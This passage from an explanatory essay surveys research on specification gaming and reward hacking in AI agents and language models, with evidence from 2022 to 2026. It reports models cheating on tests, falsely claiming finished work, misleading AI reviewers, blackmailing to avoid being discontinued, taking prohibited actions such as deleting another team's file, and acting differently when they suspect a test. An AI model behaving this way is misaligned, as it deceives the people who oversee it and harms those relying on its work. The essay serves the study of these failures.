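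The blinking platforms are a doubtful example of tampering. The agent triggered a bug that awarded points, but there is no sign that it altered the scoring code, and it didn't change anyone's preferences. Krakovna acknowledged that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, and that this seemed qualitatively different from exploiting bugs. Her distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Leike and colleagues note that gaming calls for a more accurate reward model, while tampering may call for more secure software and hardware and better protection for the feedback.

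### The three challenges

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that solving specification gaming involves at least three challenges:

- capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function
- avoiding false assumptions about the environment, or designing agents that correct them
- preventing reward tampering

A LessWrong reader thought the first challenge would cover the others, and Krakovna replied that even a perfect reward function needs an implementation. Her reply is convincing about tampering. Leike and colleagues observe that, if acceptable behavior is possible at all, there is a reward function that rewards only acceptable behavior. Such a function would never reward hijacking the computer that calculates the reward. But the agent learns from the number that computer produces, and after a hijacking, the number no longer comes from the function. Krakovna's reply is weaker when applied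 to false assumptions about the environment. A reward that correctly captured walking would give the robot nothing for sliding along the ground, even in a simulator whose faulty physics made sliding easy.

### Two assessments from 2026

Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the state of alignment in a January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*. Reinforcement learning had become a much larger part of training language models, and the early models trained heavily with it had worried him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that period were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he now says didn't age well.

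He changed his mind because simple interventions worked. To deal with behavior like the blackmail, his colleagues added some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modeling. The problem essentially disappeared from Anthropic's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and hadn't come back. His broader evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

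Leike still considers the hardest part unsolved. These interventions depend on people being able to read and understand what models do. Once people can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. Recursive reward modeling, proposed in 2018, was meant to solve this problem.

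Jan Leike hopes to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and is trustworthy enough to take over the work. Anthropic has since reported that automated researchers closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to perfect safety scores on ten alignment failures, including reward hacking. But Anthropic chose problems where a fix can be tested against an objective benchmark. To study the harder problem of supervising systems that people can't follow, Anthropic has a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and a strong model stand in for the system. Researchers can measure progress in this setup because they know the right answers, which they wouldn't know when supervising a system they couldn't follow.

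Ryan Greenblatt gives a much less favorable account of current models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, they often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, or cheated without making it clear. In one setup, a model had to declare that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes did so falsely. Greenblatt thinks training on work that is hard to grade has rewarded the models for appearing to succeed. He doesn't think they have a coherent plan to do harm.

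Greenblatt also had other AIs review the work. This helped, especially when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, but misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewers that a failed task had succeeded. That is a bad sign for recursive reward modeling, which needs AI assistants that can't be misled into a favorable evaluation.

The two assessments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Leike relies largely on audits that try to provoke serious misconduct, while Greenblatt describes the quality and honesty of ordinary work at the limit of what the models can do. A model could improve greatly on the audits and still oversell an unfinished project. Greenblatt's evidence is one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks, so it can't establish how common the behavior is. Leike's evidence comes from a company assessing its own models with a measure that also guides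 their training, and Greenblatt suspects that companies overfit to such measures.

Greenblatt gives about a 70 percent chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that they will virtually disappear, on tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about whether the work is good.

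## How the post has been cited and whether its prediction held

No scholarly index seems to have a dated count of the post's citations. Researchers who cite it mostly do so to define the problem and to say that it is common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite it when they introduce the term, and again for the claim that reinforcement learning agents commonly exploit flawed scoring during training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao cite Krakovna and colleagues for a similar claim, that researchers have observed reward hacking across a variety of environments and algorithms, and for the view that nobody can list everything that counts as safe behavior.

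The claim about variety is the safer one, since a list of submitted anecdotes can't show how common gaming is.

The meaning of "specification gaming" has also changed. In most of the post's examples, an agent learned to exploit the same reward that was training it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues study trained language models that are given tasks in plain language. They count an action as gaming if the developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function, which need not be the one used in training. In one setting, a customer service model is instructed to give each customer a link for rating its performance. The model games the task if it withholds the link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones.

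This wider use makes sense because people care how deployed models behave, but it makes the literal specification harder to identify. The boat's specification was the game's score, while the customer service model's is a prompt together with a rating that the model may or may not be trying to raise.

### What the post predicted

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. A slightly wrong reward can therefore be harmless for years and then become harmful, and specifying the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

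The prediction is about what happens when the agent improves and the specification stays the same. It doesn't imply that the most capable models will cheat the most, since their developers may have written better specifications or trained them not to cheat. Much of the later evidence comes from comparing models that differ in both capability and specification, so it tests the prediction only indirectly.

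### Larger agents on the same flawed reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) doesn't cite the post, but it provides the clearest test of the post's prediction. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, so that for a given proxy the largest was between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

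The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from an on-ramp, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Networks above a certain size parked the car on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway, but the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

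Other kinds of ability mattered besides network size. In an Atari task, longer training raised the proxy reward, but the true reward rose at first and then fell. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward.

A sudden drop is a particular problem because the smaller agents look fine. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of an agent that people had already checked. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. One detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89 percent of the time in a traffic task but only 45 percent in the COVID task, which is worse than guessing. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks and the agents still went wrong.

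Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward, which makes them less convincing than the three traffic failures. In the insulin task, larger networks better protected the patient from dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In the COVID task, a larger network kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average by acting early. The failure was that it imposed rules before people could see a reason for them, which is politically damaging.

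Four of the proxies did no damage as the networks grew. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so scored more points in the actual game. This is consistent with the prediction, which is only that a better algorithm may find a harmful loophole, because some flawed rewards have none worth exploiting.

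### Reasoning models

Companies train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier language model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after this training, using four pairs whose weights anyone can download. In every pair, the reasoning model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases ranging from 32 percent, for the OLMo 3 models, to 170 percent.

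The OLMo comparison probably understates the effect, because its "before" model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. The smallest increase in the other three pairs was 56 percent.

The rate rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. All of these models had trained on math and coding problems. They may have learned to cheat on coding tasks because cheating on them had earned reward in training, not because the models had become more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training runs, so they could not say how much of the increase came from rewarded exploits and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces.

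Ability seems to explain part of it. In the data entry setting, a model has to complete several tasks from text files, one of which is empty. A loose check looks only at whether each answer exists and has the right format, so a model can game it by inventing an answer for the empty file. Some of the models without reasoning training had trouble getting far enough to cheat at all.

Giving the same model more time to reason isolates ability better, and it had a weak effect on gaming. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

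### The gridworlds again

Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the goal or the rewards.

In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini received an average observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. A similar gap appeared in the Absent Supervisor environment, where its observed reward was 28.09 and its hidden reward 13.39. The observed reward in that environment penalizes the agent for taking a shortcut through a hazardous area, but only when a supervisor is present. The models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there.

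A comparison between two versions of Qwen3-235B, only one of which reasons at length, gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models game specifications more. In the tomato task, the plain version's observed and hidden rewards were both 5.01. The reasoning version got more observed reward (7.78) but less hidden reward (3.78), as the post would predict. In the boat race, however, only the reasoning version sailed the intended laps.

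An agent can also earn a high hidden reward by accident. One environment tests whether an agent will let people interrupt it. The reasoning version of Qwen earned nearly the maximum hidden reward there because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden reward didn't. They add to the post's argument by suggesting that a language model starts out competent enough to find a routine that raises the observed reward, and settles into it before exploring enough to discover the safe one. Neither a larger model nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved this.

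### Gaming or misunderstanding

A model that doesn't know the goal may have guessed it wrong. To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told the plain version of Qwen to complete laps in the boat race.

| Model in the boat race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain, no stated goal | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen, plain, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen, reasoning, no stated goal | 24.07 | 48.42 |
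| GPT-5-mini, no stated goal | 9.43 | 12.66 |

The plain version did much better when it was told the goal, but it still did worse than the reasoning version did without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that an unclear prompt is not the main cause of the failure.

That seems right, but the failure probably wasn't gaming. Without a stated goal, the plain version did badly on the observed reward too, so it wasn't satisfying even the literal specification. Knowing the goal made it play better. GPT-5-mini did step back and forth on an arrow tile, like the agents in 2017, but earned less than half the observed reward that the reasoning version got for sailing laps. The tomato and supervisor results are better evidence of gaming, because there the observed reward was well above the hidden one.

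In other experiments, wording made much more difference. In a small chess test in November 2026, rewording the task cut the use of a chess engine from 20 of 20 games to 1 of 10, a drop too large to be luck even with so few games. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to use a particular exploit nearly eliminated it in a setting where a model could log invalid sales to reach its quota. The same kind of instruction had much less effect on programming problems with one incorrect test, where models continued to write code that passed the bad test. The researchers also point out that in practice nobody knows every exploit to forbid.

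Models sometimes cheat even when the rules are clear. The Decoder reports on cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI safety institute, in which models had to find hidden strings in simulated environments by a defined route. All five models sometimes used workarounds or prohibited actions. Over 475 runs per model, the rate ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When the institute questioned the models afterward, their answers described the attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of the models may really have misunderstood what was allowed.

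The post's definition covers these cases whether the model misunderstands the rule or knowingly breaks it, but a clearer prompt can help only when the model has misunderstood.

### Capable models that rarely cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December, shows that greater ability did not always mean more gaming among the models of late 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8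 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is a broad notion of reward hacking, closer to carelessness with other people's property than to the boat in the lagoon, so a low score means somewhat more than not exploiting the grader.

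The rate differs so much between companies that ability can't be what determines it. The institute's cybersecurity results also suggest this, since three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent of runs, with no steady rise. These results don't refute the prediction, however, because Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed while the agent improved, whereas these models come from different training programs. Some developers have also worked hard to remove the behavior. Leike, for example, has described simple interventions that succeeded at Anthropic. If that work explains the low rates, it supports the post's advice that specification deserves more attention as systems improve.

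How often a model cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, using more than 20,000 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the same model cheats in a team.

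### Behaving well for the grader's sake

This kind of test also can't show why a model behaved well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on that reasoning. The spinning boat hacked its reward but wasn't reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it considers writing the expected test answers into its code but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. On Gray Swan's test, that model would look as honest as one that never considered cheating.

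Apollo Research says in *Scheming research* that visible misbehavior is dropping in the leading models, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or only getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other learns the reverse. If the first copy then favors completing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader.

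The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early snapshot broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. On coding tasks, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, even on whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over the run.

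This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from unfinished snapshots that OpenAI had not trained for safety. It doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra avoids cheating only to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues do give a reason to be cautious about reassuring scores. In one of their transcripts, GPT-5.5 recognized that a conflict between a grader and a user was a test, and sided with the user. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, but a model could still notice that it is being tested.

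The effect may not be general, either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The Olmo 3 pair had also shown the smallest increase in gaming in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison.
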